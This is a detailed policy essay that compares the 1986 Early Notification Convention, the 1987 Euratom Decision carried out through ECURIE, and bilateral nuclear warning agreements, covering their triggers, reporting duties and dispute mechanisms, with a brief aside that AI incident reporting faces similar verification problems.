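# ECURIE and Neighbour-to-Neighbour Nuclear Notification Agreements, and What They Suggest for AI

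## The 1986 convention and the agreements around it

Nuclear notification agreements are treaties and other binding rules that require a state to warn other states if it has a nuclear accident. The broadest is the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (the Early Notification Convention), which governments adopted in Vienna on 26 September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl accident. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations system's nuclear organisation, administers it. Members of the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) have further duties towards one another under a decision their Council adopted on 14 December 1987 (the 1987 Decision). They carry out these duties through a message system called the European Community Urgent Radiological Information Exchange (ECURIE). Many neighbouring states have also signed bilateral notification agreements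 with each other.

A notification is the first official notice from one state to another that an accident has happened. It is short, and fuller technical information follows. States send and receive these messages through contact points, which are offices staffed day and night. Protective measures are the steps a government takes to shield the public from radiation, such as evacuating people, telling them to stay indoors, restricting the sale of contaminated food, or handing out iodine tablets, which keep the thyroid gland from absorbing radioactive iodine. Iodine tablets help little if people take them late, and the same is largely true of staying indoors, so a warning loses much of its value within hours.

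### From Chernobyl to a treaty

Reactor 4 of the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government kept silent for almost three days and spoke only after Sweden had detected radiation, as the news agency EFE recalled in Exame's *Chernobyl, 40 anos* (2026). Lars Högberg, who headed the Swedish Nuclear Power Inspectorate from 1989 to 1999, described the political effect in a 2006 bulletin of KSU, a Swedish nuclear training and safety centre. He wrote that the accident gave governments, above all in Europe, direct experience of public alarm about contamination from another country, and convinced politicians that they needed stronger agreements than the general technical cooperation that the IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency then offered.

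The IAEA's General Conference adopted the notification convention at a special session. The convention needed the consent of only three states to take effect. Czechoslovakia, Denmark and Norway gave theirs on the first day by signing without any need to ratify later, according to the Dutch government's Treaty Database entry *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*. The convention entered into force on 27 October 1986. The Soviet Union ratified it before the end of that year, followed by the United States in 1988, France in 1989 and the United Kingdom in 1990. A companion treaty on assistance after an accident came into force in February 1987.

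### What a state must do

Article 1 of the *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986, reproduced by the Centre for International Law) applies to an accident that releases radioactive material, or probably will, if the release could affect radiation safety in another country. It covers every nuclear reactor, wherever it is, every plant that makes or reprocesses nuclear fuel, waste facilities, and the transport and storage of fuel and waste. It also covers radioisotopes for medicine, industry, farming and research, and those that generate power on spacecraft.

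The list omits nuclear weapons. Under Article 3, states may choose to report other nuclear accidents, and the five nuclear-weapon states publicly promised to do so. India, which ratified in January 1988, called the omission a serious defect but said it was joining because of those promises. Italy and Saudi Arabia wanted states to report every accident, including those whose effects stay within one country. All three governments accepted the convention, though they would have preferred one that required more of its members.

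Once an accident meets the conditions, the state must notify the IAEA and every state that the release has reached or may reach, whether or not those states have joined the convention. It can notify them directly or through the IAEA. This first message must go out "forthwith" and give the nature of the accident, the time and, where appropriate, the exact place. The IAEA must then inform all the parties, its own member states, any other state at risk and the relevant international organisations, so distant governments hear of the accident from the IAEA rather than from the country where it happened.

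The fuller information must follow "promptly". Neither word has a number of hours attached to it. Article 5 divides this information into eight heads:

- the time, place and nature of the accident
- the facility or activity involved
- the cause, known or assumed, and the likely course of events, so far as they bear on the release across the border
- the character of the release, including the substances, their quantity and the height at which they enter the air
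- present and forecast weather and water conditions
- the results of environmental monitoring
- the protective measures that the state has taken or plans outside the site
- the expected behaviour of the release over time

The items on the list are those needed to forecast where the contamination will go. From the quantity released, the release height and the weather forecast, a neighbouring authority can estimate which districts the plume will cross and when, and then check its estimate against the monitoring results. The notifying state must send only the data it has at the time, with updates until the emergency ends. That is sensible for the first confused hours, though it also means that a state that takes few measurements will not have much data to send.

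The receiving government may use the information freely unless the sender gave it in confidence. It may also request more information or consultations, and the notifying state must respond promptly, as far as is reasonably practicable. Article 7 requires each party to name its responsible authorities and a contact point that is available continuously. The IAEA also keeps such a contact point, and it maintains and distributes the list of national authorities and contact points.

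Under Article 8 of the convention, a party that has no nuclear activities of its own and borders a non-party with an active nuclear programme can ask the IAEA to investigate whether a radiation monitoring system is feasible. The non-party has no duty under the convention to warn its neighbour, so instruments at the border are the next best source of warning.

Few such neighbours remain. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, on its page *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, counts 136 parties: 132 states, Euratom, and the United Nations agencies for food, health and weather. It lists 31 of the states as having at least one operating nuclear power plant. The IAEA, in the Exame report, also counts 31 countries with nuclear power. If the two counts refer to the same countries, as they appear to, every country that runs a nuclear power plant has joined. An agreement's breadth is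 the share of the relevant states that it binds, and for civil nuclear power the convention's breadth could hardly be greater.

### Disputes

The convention has no inspectors and no penalties. If one state thinks that another warned it late or failed to warn it, the two must first consult under Article 11. If they have not settled the dispute within a year, either can take it to arbitration or to the International Court of Justice. If it goes to arbitration and they cannot agree within six months on how to organise it, either may ask the President of the Court or the Secretary-General of the United Nations to appoint arbitrators.

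A state can decline this whole second stage when it joins. Declarations in the Treaty Database show that at least nine of the 31 countries with working nuclear power plants have done so: Argentina, Belarus, China, France, India, Iran, Pakistan, Romania and Russia. In May 2025 the database recorded the same choice by Uzbekistan, which had joined that April. A state that declines also cannot take others to court or arbitration under the convention, so a dispute with any of these countries can go no further than negotiation unless both sides agree.

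Russia, Romania and Pakistan all gave the same general reason for refusing, that no international dispute should go to arbitration or to the Court without the consent of every party in each case. The refusals therefore should not be read as reluctance to warn. The procedure is also far too slow to matter during an emergency. At most it could establish afterwards that a state had broken its duty, and the prospect of such a finding might make governments more careful. Many of the governments with the largest nuclear programmes do not face that prospect. They keep to the convention because they want to be warned themselves and to avoid the embarrassment of another Chernobyl.

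### Room for further agreements

The governments that drafted the convention allowed for other agreements on the subject. In the preamble they noted the usefulness of bilateral and multilateral arrangements for exchanging information, and under Article 9 parties "may consider, where deemed appropriate" making such arrangements. The article creates no duty, so a state that signs nothing further still complies fully.

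Article 10 has more legal weight. It preserves the parties' mutual rights and duties under existing agreements, and under future ones that accord with the convention's object and purpose. Two neighbours that have promised each other more than the convention requires therefore cannot use its weaker rule as an excuse to do less. Article 10 presumably would not protect a later agreement in which two states undertook to hide accidents from a third, because that would conflict with the convention's object and purpose.

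By the end of the decade, there were many agreements for Article 10 to protect. The IAEA's *Bilateral, Regional and Multilateral Agreements Relating to Co-operation* (1990) collects the nuclear safety agreements that member states had submitted. The bilateral agreements fill more than 450 pages, and the regional ones fewer than twenty. The bilateral page count is inflated because many texts are printed in two or three languages, and many of the agreements concern routine exchanges of technical and regulatory information. But a good number explicitly deal with early notification, including three that the Soviet Union concluded with Denmark, Finland and Austria in 1987 and 1988. Some of the others predate the Chernobyl accident.

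### Euratom and the duty of 1980

The two conventions of 1986 created the first worldwide obligation to raise the alarm immediately. EFE's report in Exame describes this as the first obligation of its kind, but western Europe already had a similar rule from Euratom.

Euratom dates from 1957 and was one of three European Communities. The chapter *Nuclear Safety and Security in Europe* describes how the European Economic Community developed into today's European Union, the Coal and Steel Community expired in 2002, and Euratom survives with its separate legal personality largely unchanged. Its treaty requires it to set uniform safety standards to protect workers and the public from radiation. Member states must also monitor radioactivity in air, water and soil continuously and send the results to the European Commission, the Community's executive.

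The notification duty was part of those safety standards. Article 45(5) of Directive 80/836/Euratom (Council of the European Communities, *Directive 1980/836*, 1980) required that any accident that exposed the population be reported urgently, "when the circumstances so require", to neighbouring member states and the Commission. The directive defined an accident as an unforeseen event that damages an installation or disrupts its normal operation and is likely to give at least one person a radiation dose above the legal limit. For a member of the public, that limit was then 5 millisieverts a year over the whole body. The duty did not depend on radioactive material crossing a border, so on this point it went further than the worldwide treaty of 1986.

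The rule was otherwise limited. It was one sentence in a directive mostly about worker safety and everyday exposure limits. It did not list the information to send or provide contact points, and the phrase about circumstances left much to the judgement of the government that had the accident. The rule also applied only within the Community. Member states had to have the directive in place by June 1984, nearly two years before Chernobyl, but the Soviet Union was not a member and had no obligations to them under it.

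In the preamble to the *Council Decision of 14 December 1987 on Community arrangements* (Council of the European Communities, 1987), ministers cited Article 45(5) and said Chernobyl had shown that the Commission needed to receive all relevant information promptly and in an agreed format. They also noted that every member state had signed the Early Notification Convention. For most of them, however, signing was not yet consent to be bound. Dates in the Treaty Database show that only Denmark, of the Community's twelve members, was formally a party in December 1987. The Netherlands had declared that it would apply the convention provisionally. France, West Germany and Spain consented to be bound in 1989, Belgium in 1999 and Luxembourg in 2000. The 1987 Decision covered all twelve at once and gave them three months to comply, so for most of the Community the smaller and deeper arrangement took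 legal effect before the worldwide one. Euratom joined the convention only in November 2006, almost nineteen years after ministers had announced that it would take part.

The table compares the three layers. Its list of non-EU ECURIE members comes from WordDisk, an online encyclopaedia, and may be out of date.

| Layer | Agreement and date | Members | Whom a state must tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide | Early Notification Convention, adopted 26 September 1986, in force 27 October 1986 | 132 states and four international organisations | The IAEA, and every state that the release affects or may affect |
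| European | 1987 Decision of 14 December 1987, carried out through ECURIE | The 27 EU member states, with Switzerland, Norway and North Macedonia taking part in ECURIE | The European Commission, and member states likely to feel the effects; the Commission informs the rest |
| Two-state | Bilateral agreements of various dates, some from before 1986 | Two states each | The other state |

One accident can require notification under all three layers. Suppose a Danish nuclear facility had suffered a serious release in 1989 and Denmark had ordered widespread measures to protect its population. The convention would have required Denmark to notify the IAEA and any country in the path of the release. The 1987 Decision would have required it to notify the Commission, and also West Germany if the effects were likely to reach that far. Sweden was not yet in the Community, but it had signed an early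 notification agreement with Denmark in 1986, so it could have expected a warning under both that agreement and the convention.

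## What sets off the duty to notify

Each agreement has its own trigger, a condition that obliges a state to notify others. The Early Notification Convention is triggered by a release of radioactive material that may cross a border, and the 1987 Decision by a government's decision to protect its public. In the Danish example, the government had to give warnings under all three layers because the release was serious, could reach other countries and led to widespread protective measures. If Denmark had ordered no measures, or if the release could not have left the country, some of those duties would not have applied.

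ECURIE has had a reputation as the stricter of the two systems since before it was adopted. The Commission sent its proposal to the Council in April 1987, and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin* summarised it as "supplementing and widening" the convention. The proposed improvements included a broader scope and a trigger with "more precise criteria". Both claims are about half right for the text that ministers adopted that December.

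### The convention: a release that may cross a border

Article 1 of the convention, in the text that the Centre for International Law reproduces, applies only if four things are true:

- The accident involves a listed facility or activity that belongs to the state, or to people or companies under its jurisdiction or control.
- Radioactive material escapes, or is likely to.
- The release has crossed a border, or may do so.
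- The release could be "of radiological safety significance for another State".

A release has to be likely, but its effects abroad need only be possible: it "may" cross a border and "could" matter on the other side. Officials who expect a release therefore cannot stay silent just because the wind will probably keep it within their own country. The likelihood of a release is the harder condition to meet. In the first hours of a reactor accident, the operators may well believe that they will restore cooling in time. As long as they honestly believe this and nothing has escaped, the state has no duty to tell anyone.

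The convention sets no dose or quantity for "significance". The term refers to safety in the receiving country, but the state where the accident happened has to judge it, perhaps without knowing the dose at which its neighbour would tell people to stay indoors or take milk off the market. A release that one government considers trivial may be enough to make another act.

Only the state responsible for the facility has a duty to notify. A state is responsible for facilities under its jurisdiction as well as those on its territory, so it must also report an accident on its nuclear-powered merchant ship far from home. A country that the radioactive cloud merely passes over has no duty to notify anyone, even if it detects the contamination first. Sweden would have been in that position in April 1986 if the convention had been in force.

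### The 1987 Decision: measures to protect the public

The Council of the European Communities put a different event at the centre of the 1987 Decision. The duty arises when a member state decides to take "measures of a wide-spread nature" to protect the general public in a radiological emergency. Sending plant workers home does not count, because they are not the general public. The emergency must also follow from one of these events:

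- an accident on the member's own territory, at a listed facility, with a significant release that has happened or is likely
- the detection, at home or abroad, of abnormal radioactivity that is likely to harm public health in that member state
- an accident at a listed facility anywhere else, again with a significant release, actual or likely
- any other accident with such a release

The 1987 Decision's list of facilities is almost word for word the convention's. Any extra scope the Decision has on this point comes from the last item, which has no list attached. That item would cover a lost radioactive source that a steelworks melts down with its scrap. As worded, it would even cover an accident with a nuclear weapon, although whether Euratom law applies to military material at all is a separate question.

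The item on detection applies even when nobody knows where the radioactivity came from. For example, a member that finds contamination in its milk and bans the sale must notify at once.

Together, the four items cover almost every emergency that would make a government act, so the duty to notify depends mainly on the decision to act. This changes who must send the message. Under the convention, one accident places a duty on one state. Under the 1987 Decision, every member that takes widespread measures must notify, so if a cloud from outside the Community led eight members to restrict food, all eight would have to notify. The first message under the convention describes the accident, while the first message under the 1987 Decision describes the measures and the reasons for taking them.

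The claim about "more precise criteria" is harder to accept in full. Whether a government has made a decision is a precise criterion. But the 1987 Decision does not define "wide-spread", "significant release" or "abnormal levels", and officials can disagree about whether each applies during an emergency.

Read strictly, the text also leaves out a purely precautionary evacuation, ordered while the government still thinks a significant release is unlikely. A government is unlikely to rely on this exception, because it would have to tell the Commission that there was probably no danger after telling the people it was evacuating that there was.

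Article 2(2) is meant to bring the warning forward. Under it, a member "should whenever possible" tell the Commission and the members likely to be affected that it intends to take such measures without delay. This could be very useful near a border, where people will soon hear on the radio that the authorities on the other side are moving families, and will want to know what their own government advises. But the main duties in Article 2 use "shall" and this one uses "should", so a member is not bound to notify anyone until it decides to take measures. Advance notice also covers only intended measures, so a government that intends none has nothing to announce.

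### Five cases

The table applies both rules to five situations. It concerns only duties, since a government may always choose to send more.

| Situation | Early Notification Convention | 1987 Decision | Which reaches further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coolant leaks inside a reactor building. No release is likely, and the government takes no protective measures. | No duty | No duty | Neither |
| A government evacuates a town deep inside a large country after a serious release. Officials are confident that nothing of significance can reach another state. | No duty | Duty to notify | 1987 Decision |
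| A radioactive cloud from abroad leads a member to restrict food across the country. | No duty for that member; the accident state has one if it is a party | Duty to notify | 1987 Decision |
| A significant release is likely to reach a neighbour, and the accident state takes no protective measures. | Duty to notify | No duty for the accident state | Convention |
| A release is likely, and a government advises people in one border district to take iodine tablets. | Almost certainly a duty | Depends on the meaning of "wide-spread" | Convention, unless one district is enough |

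A coolant leak that the staff control, with nothing escaping from the building, meets neither test. Coolant is the fluid, usually water, that carries heat away from the reactor core, and losing it can lead to a serious accident. Article 3 of the convention permits a state to report such a leak. ECURIE also allows urgent messages about other events "with potential radiological consequences", according to the login page of its message platform, the European Commission's *European Community Urgent Radiological Information Exchange (ECURIE)*. Slovenia chose to alert the other members after a leak of this kind at its Krško plant in 2008.

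The year after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the European Commission (1980) singled out a recommendation for a system to communicate "abnormal events" at nuclear power stations rapidly. Such a trigger would have covered the coolant leak. It would presumably also have covered many faults that led to nothing serious, and people who receive many warnings like that stop reading them carefully. The 1987 Decision has no such trigger. The agreements the Nordic governments made with each other in 1986 and 1987 come closer, because they also cover safety-related events that lead to emergency measures inside a plant.

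ECURIE is most clearly stricter than the convention when an evacuation takes place far inland. Suppose that France evacuated a town near a reactor in the centre of the country, and forecasts showed the contamination settling well short of any border. The convention would not require France to notify anyone, but the 1987 Decision would require it to notify the Commission, which would then have to inform all the other members.

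Other governments have good reasons to want that news. Some of their citizens will be in the area, and some of them may run reactors of the same design. The most important reason is trade. In a common market, milk and vegetables from a contaminated district can reach shops in another country within a day or two, even if no radioactive cloud has crossed the border. The term "transboundary release" would not naturally cover those shipments.

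How often this broader duty would matter depends on geography. France, Spain and Sweden have places from which a release might not reach a neighbour. Luxembourg has none, and Belgium and the Netherlands have few. In small member states, nearly any accident serious enough to require an evacuation would also meet the convention's test.

In 1986, most of western Europe experienced a radioactive cloud from abroad. The convention places no duty to notify on a country in that position, because the accident happened elsewhere. A worldwide treaty for warning those at risk can manage without such a duty, since the accident state should already have notified everyone. But that state may have notified them late or given few details, and even a perfect notification would not include the measures a third country had taken in response.

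Under the 1987 Decision, a member that restricts food across its territory must notify its partners, whether it knows of a particular accident or has only its own measurements. Food restrictions seem to count as measures to protect the public. The Decision does not list such measures, but the information that must follow a notification includes test results for food, animal feed and drinking water.

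The positions are reversed when a release is likely to cross a border but the accident state takes no measures. The convention then requires that state to give a warning, but the 1987 Decision does not yet. A government could take no measures without acting in bad faith. The plant may be on the coast or near a frontier, with the wind blowing away from the country's own towns. The expected dose may be below the level at which that government acts but above the level at which its neighbour does. Or the government may still be deciding. Under the Decision, the first ECURIE notification would have to come from the neighbour, once it had detected the radioactivity and decided to protect its own people. That would be too late to help the neighbour much, but it would help other members further along the cloud's path.

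Today the convention largely fills this gap. Every EU state that runs a nuclear power plant is a party to it, and Article 7 of the 1987 Decision preserves members' duties under other treaties. Euratom is also a party, so the Commission should receive the news through the IAEA even if nobody sends an ECURIE message. The gap was wider when the 1987 Decision took effect, because eleven of the twelve members had not yet fully joined the convention. They had only the loosely worded 1980 Euratom rule, though that rule did not depend on protective measures.

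The convention is fairly easy to apply to iodine advice in one border district, because if a release is likely and dangerous enough for people near the frontier to need tablets, it may well cross the border and matter on the other side. The 1987 Decision is harder to apply, because the duty depends on whether the advice is "wide-spread". In its ordinary sense the word refers to area, and one district out of dozens is not a wide area. But it could also refer to the kind of measure. Advice to everyone in a place would then count, while steps for a few identified people, such as treating the passengers of one contaminated vehicle, would not.

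The second reading fits the purpose of the decision better. In the preamble, ministers said the arrangements would ensure that all members heard promptly of a radiological emergency. Under the other reading, a member could hand out iodine tablets near a border without notifying anyone, which would defeat that aim where a neighbour is most exposed. The European Commission also appears to take a broad view. Its description of the duty on the login page omits the qualifier and says members must report any radiological emergency for which they decide "to take measures to protect their population". The website does not change the law, however, so a government that wanted to stay silent could still cite the qualifier in the legal text. Most governments would probably notify anyway, because an unnecessary notification does little harm and an omitted one could cause a scandal.

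### The official reasons

The Commission's proposal, COM(1987)135, already tied the duty to a government's decision. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's summary, the exchange of information was to begin "whenever a Member State decided that emergency measures were needed" to protect the public. The summary does not include "wide-spread". The Council may have added the word during the following eight months, which would have narrowed the duty, or the summary may have left it out. The proposal's title, as given in Bloch von Blottnitz's *Rapport fait au nom de la commission de l'environnement*, the European Parliament's report on the proposal, refers to a system for rapidly exchanging information in cases of abnormal radioactivity or a nuclear accident, which suggests a trigger based on events instead.

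Those eight months were fast for twelve governments. EU Monitor's *Decision 1987/600* (1987) records that the decision took effect on 21 December 1987, when the members were notified, so they had three months, until March 1988, to comply. The Commission had wanted the decision adopted quickly, and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency explained that early adoption would give the Community an effective system that did not depend on the convention.

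The only justification for this trigger in the agency's summary is the phrase about precise criteria. The preamble to the 1987 Decision adds the aim of applying uniform standards for protecting the population throughout the Community, which partly explains the choice. If ministers wanted twelve governments to protect people to the same standard, they needed to know as soon as any government had acted, and on what grounds. Whether radioactive material had crossed a border was less important for this purpose.

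Concern about food gave them a further reason. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency wrote that the data that members exchanged after Chernobyl had been too poor to assess the hazards properly, including those from contaminated food. The Community had set temporary limits on radioactivity in farm imports in 1986 and then extended them twice. On 14 December 1987, the date of the 1987 Decision, foreign ministers also reached a common position on permanent rules for food after any future accident, as the British agriculture minister John Gummer told Parliament (Hansard, 1987). He said that Italy still had to confirm its support, and that the agreement would let the Community regulate imports and internal trade under rules set in advance.

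The Council adopted those food rules on 22 December. Their preamble, reproduced on EU Monitor, links them to the 1987 Decision. The Commission would learn of an accident, or of unusually high radioactivity, through the Decision or the convention, and the Community could then set limits. A 2014 Council text for the regulation that was to replace those rules, also on EU Monitor, keeps the same link.

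The trigger looks less odd alongside the food rules. It works best in the two cases where food is the main worry, the inland evacuation and the radioactive cloud from abroad. If one member bans a product and another does not, this creates a problem for the common market regardless of the weather.

The notification rule contains no numerical limit comparable to those the Commission proposed for food. In May 1987, for example, the Commission proposed a limit for dairy products of 1,000 becquerels of caesium per kilogram (a becquerel is one radioactive decay per second).

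None of this explains why ministers did not add a likely cross-border release as a second trigger. One more clause would have covered governments that fail to act. Perhaps ministers relied on the convention to cover them. But the Commission had presented its system as able to operate independently of the convention, and it could not do so when a government failed to act.

### What a decision-based trigger gains and loses

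The main advantage of tying the duty to a government's decision is that others can check whether the duty arose. An evacuation order records when it was issued, and thousands of people know when the evacuation began. A member's partners can tell whether it was late by comparing the time of the order with the time of the message. The convention's trigger is much harder to check, because someone would have to establish what the plant's instruments showed, what the weather forecast was, and what officials believed at each hour about the chance of a release and its effects abroad. The state where the accident happened holds most of that evidence. AI incidents raise the same difficulty, because the company that runs a system usually holds the logs.

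The decision-based rule is also easier to follow. The government has to decide about protective measures in any case, and its checklist can include sending a notification whenever it orders them. The convention requires a second assessment, of possible harm in another country, when the same few experts are busiest at home. That assessment is also politically unpleasant, because notifying under the convention means conceding that the country's own accident may harm its neighbours, who might then claim damages. An ECURIE notification is easier to send because it reports what a government is doing for its own people.

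Tying the duty to a government's decision to protect people can delay the warning. Suppose that a reactor stands 36 kilometres from a border and the wind blows towards the border at 18 kilometres an hour. Radioactive material would arrive two hours after the release. If the government took three hours from the release to decide on an evacuation, its duty under the 1987 Decision would begin an hour after the material reached people across the border. Under the convention, the duty would have begun when the release became likely, which might have been before anything escaped. A government that orders an evacuation as soon as it expects a release gives warning at the same time under either rule, so the delay is longest with the governments that are slowest to protect people.

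It also lets a government avoid the duty by taking no protective measures. A government that did this to hide an accident would leave its own citizens exposed and face their anger when the facts came out. That is a strong deterrent when a large release happens near a large town, and an evacuation there would be so visible that notifying other countries would reveal little more. The temptation is greater with smaller measures. A ministry hesitating over iodine advice for one district may hesitate longer if it knows that the advice could oblige it to alert the rest of Europe. If so, the rule would slightly discourage the protective measure itself, which the convention's trigger does not do.

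If the Soviet Union had been bound by both duties, Chernobyl would have triggered them at different times. The convention's duty would have arisen within hours of the explosion on 26 April, since the reactor was burning in the open. The decision-based duty would have arisen no later than the afternoon of 27 April, when the authorities evacuated Pripyat, the town beside the plant. That was well over a day after the explosion but still before Sweden detected the radiation on 28 April, so even the slower trigger would have given western Europe an earlier warning than it got. A government determined to keep quiet might have ignored either rule, but a breach of the second would have been simple to prove, because the whole population of Pripyat had taken part in the evacuation.

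A numerical threshold could also set off the duty to notify. The IAEA's collection of agreements includes criteria from the Council for Mutual Economic Assistance, the economic organisation of the Soviet Union and its allies, on the levels of radioactive release from nuclear power plants at which a member had to inform the others. They date from 1984, two years before the Chernobyl reactor exploded. A threshold removes the argument over what is "significant", which the convention and the 1987 Decision both leave open. But a government can apply it only after measuring or estimating the release, which takes time, especially if the accident has wrecked the instruments.

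EU members with nuclear power plants must now follow both the convention and the 1987 Decision, which together cover more cases than either would alone. Such a state must warn others if a release may reach them, even if it takes no protective measures at home. It must also warn them if it takes widespread protective measures, even if the release will stay inside its borders. Neither rule covers the early stage of an accident, when a release is possible but not yet likely and nobody has ordered an evacuation. Those hours would be the most valuable to a neighbour for preparing, but it will be warned then only if the government with the damaged reactor chooses to do so or a further agreement between the two requires it.

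## What ECURIE members owe one another, and what binds them

When a member decides to take widespread measures to protect its public, the 1987 Decision sets out whom that member must tell and what happens next. For the government taking the measures, the Decision is only slightly deeper than the Early Notification Convention, where depth is how much an agreement requires of its members beyond what they would do without it. Much of the wording is the same. But the Decision requires far more of the other members and the European Commission than the convention does. It also comes under a court whose jurisdiction no member can refuse.

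### The member that takes the measures

Under Article 2 of the text that the Council of the European Communities adopted, the member taking protective measures must "forthwith" notify the Commission and any members that the emergency affects or is likely to affect, stating the measures and the reasons for them. The IAEA convention also requires its first message "forthwith", and neither text defines the word. Under both agreements, the sender judges which neighbours are at risk. A misjudgement should do limited harm, because the IAEA or the Commission passes the first message on to the other states.

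The member must then "promptly" send whatever information it has that could help those states limit the consequences. Article 3 lists nine kinds of information. Seven cover the same information as the convention's eight categories, and the other two are the results of tests on food, animal feed and drinking water, and the steps the member has taken or plans to take to inform the public. Food tests matter because of the common market. A health ministry that knows when its neighbour will make an announcement can prepare answers before its own citizens start calling. Under the Decision, a member must also report the cause and course of an accident even if the contamination will stay inside the country, whereas the convention requires this only so far as they bear on a release across a border.

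Both texts require updates until the emergency ends. After that, the Decision also requires the member to keep reporting radioactivity in the environment, food, feed and water to the Commission under Article 36 of the Euratom Treaty, which governs routine monitoring reports. This duty has no end date, which is useful because caesium-137 has a half-life of about thirty years and can turn up in mushrooms and game long after a government has declared an emergency over.

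The convention requires more than the 1987 Decision on one point, because it obliges the notifying state to answer requests for further information. An official in The Hague who doubts a Belgian estimate of a release can telephone Brussels, but only the convention obliges Belgium to reply.

### The members that receive the message

The two systems differ most in what they require of a state that receives a warning. Under Article 4, any member that receives the information must promptly tell the Commission what measures it has taken and what recommendations it has issued in response. It must also report, at appropriate intervals, the radioactivity that its monitoring stations find in food, feed, drinking water and the environment. The convention places neither duty on receiving states.

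If Belgium had a serious reactor accident and evacuated the surrounding towns, it would have to report under the convention. Under the Decision, the other 26 members would also have to report, whether or not the cloud reached them. Normal readings from Portugal would help show where the contamination had not gone. The duty covers any measure taken in response, however small, such as a travel warning or border checks on lorries.

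These reports also provide a check on the country where the accident happened. If Belgium underestimated its release, measurements from the countries downwind would soon contradict it. A government that knows this has less reason to misreport its figures. The reports also help when the government of the accident country is honest but has lost its instruments.

Article 4 requires members that receive a notification to report only measures they have taken and recommendations they have issued, whereas the member that sends the first notification must also report measures it plans. The official summary in EU Monitor's *Early exchange of information in the event of a radiological emergency* extends the Article 4 duty to recommendations "issued or envisaged", but the binding text does not. A notified government that plans to ban a neighbour's milk therefore does not have to report the ban until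 it has imposed it. Other members may learn of conflicting advice only after the public has heard it.

The duty to report under Article 4 also depends on a notification from a member. If a reactor in Ukraine had an accident and the Commission learned of it through the IAEA, it would forward the news to all members. Read strictly, however, Article 4 would not require them to report anything until one member took widespread measures and notified the others. Governments would presumably share their readings before then, and the Euratom Treaty already obliges them to send the Commission routine monitoring data.

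The Decision requires members to report the measures they take to protect people, but not to take the same measures. One government may order an evacuation where its neighbour would only tell people to stay indoors.

### The Commission as relay

The Commission must immediately forward what it receives under Articles 2 to 4 to the authorities of all the other members, without waiting for them to ask. The IAEA must also pass on the first notification at once, but it doesn't have to supply the fuller information that follows unless a state or organisation requests it. A distant government must therefore know that the information exists and spend time requesting it, when officials in Vienna are already busy.

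The Commission must also pass on any information it receives about nuclear accidents or significant rises in radioactivity outside the Community, especially in countries next to it. Chernobyl is the obvious reason for this rule. The Commission does not have to look for such information, and if the Soviet government had kept silent about an accident in 1988, the Commission would have had nothing to forward until somebody's instruments detected the radiation. Euratom joined the convention in 2006, which helped because the IAEA must now notify the Commission as it notifies any other party.

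Each member must name its authorities and a contact point available around the clock, and the Commission must do the same for its own service. The Decision repeats the convention here, but also requires the Commission and the national authorities to agree on detailed procedures for sending information and to test them regularly.

The convention does not require states to run tests. The IAEA runs international exercises, and British liaison officers regularly take part in them, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *The United Kingdom's Tenth National Report* (2026), but a state that never joined one would not breach the convention. A duty to test is useful because members may need the system only once in many years. Staff change jobs in the meantime, and a wrong telephone number does no visible harm until there is an accident.

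### What a government may leave out

A member must send its first message without exception. It must supply the fuller information that follows only if that information is available, and then only "as far as practicable and appropriate" and "without jeopardy to matters of national security". A government therefore cannot cite national security to avoid reporting an evacuation, though it could do so to withhold the cause of the accident.

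The convention is stricter here too, because its list of information has no exception for national security, and the phrase about practicability applies only to the details of the release. Since members keep their duties under other treaties, a member must still provide the data the convention lists if a release may reach another country. The Decision's security exception therefore matters mainly for accidents whose effects stay within the country, and for the two kinds of information the convention does not require. Military installations fall outside the Decision because the EU's Court of Justice held in 2005 that the Euratom Treaty does not apply to military uses of nuclear energy.

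Members will probably excuse more omissions with the phrase "as far as practicable and appropriate" than with national security. Nobody can expect an exact figure for the release in the first hour, and requiring one would encourage guesses. But outsiders will seldom know which measurements a ministry had at a given time, so they can hardly tell whether it omitted an item because the information was unavailable or because it was embarrassing.

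Under Article 6, as under the convention, recipients may use the information freely unless the notifying member gave it in confidence. A government may be willing to share an uncertain estimate earlier if it knows the figure will not appear in another country's newspapers. The public does not see ordinary messages directly either, because the European Commission gives access to its message platform only to nominated national authorities and international organisations with a role in radiological emergencies.

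The Commission also needs the host country's agreement to circulate or release information it receives about a site of the Joint Research Centre, its scientific service, which operates in several member states. The host must still meet its own notification duties. If Italy evacuated people around the centre's site at Ispra, it would have to notify the Commission and any members at risk, as it would after an accident at an Italian plant.

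### Why members cannot opt out

The Decision's legal basis is Article 31 of the Euratom Treaty, which sets out how the Community adopts its basic radiation safety standards. The Commission drafts a proposal after consulting a group of scientific experts. The European Parliament and the Economic and Social Committee, a body of employers, trade unions and other interest groups, give their opinions. The Council then decides by qualified majority, so no single government has a veto.

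A decision of this kind is fully binding on every state it is addressed to, and national parliaments do not have to ratify it. Members cannot attach reservations. A member can withdraw only by leaving Euratom, whereas a party to the convention can leave on one year's notice.

The two systems also differ over courts. France and Romania refused the convention's procedure for arbitration and the International Court of Justice, but as members of Euratom they cannot refuse the jurisdiction of the EU's Court of Justice. If the Commission believes that a member has broken the 1987 Decision, it can open an infringement procedure by sending a formal letter. If the reply does not satisfy the Commission, it issues a reasoned opinion, which describes the breach and sets a deadline. If the member misses the deadline, the Commission can take it to the Court. A member that ignores the judgment risks a second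 case and a fine, which the Court has been able to impose since 1993.

One member can also bring a case against another, after putting the matter to the Commission. Members must keep such disputes inside the EU system. In 2006 the Court ruled that Ireland had broken Community and Euratom law by taking the United Kingdom to an international arbitration tribunal over a nuclear fuel plant at Sellafield. Two members that disagreed about an ECURIE warning would therefore have to settle it between themselves or go to the Court.

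This threat is weaker than it looks when a member sends a single late warning. The Court generally judges whether a member is in breach as of the deadline in the reasoned opinion. A warning sent six hours late would have arrived months before that date, so the Court might well refuse to hear the case. The Commission would also have trouble proving that a member had left out data that was practicable to send.

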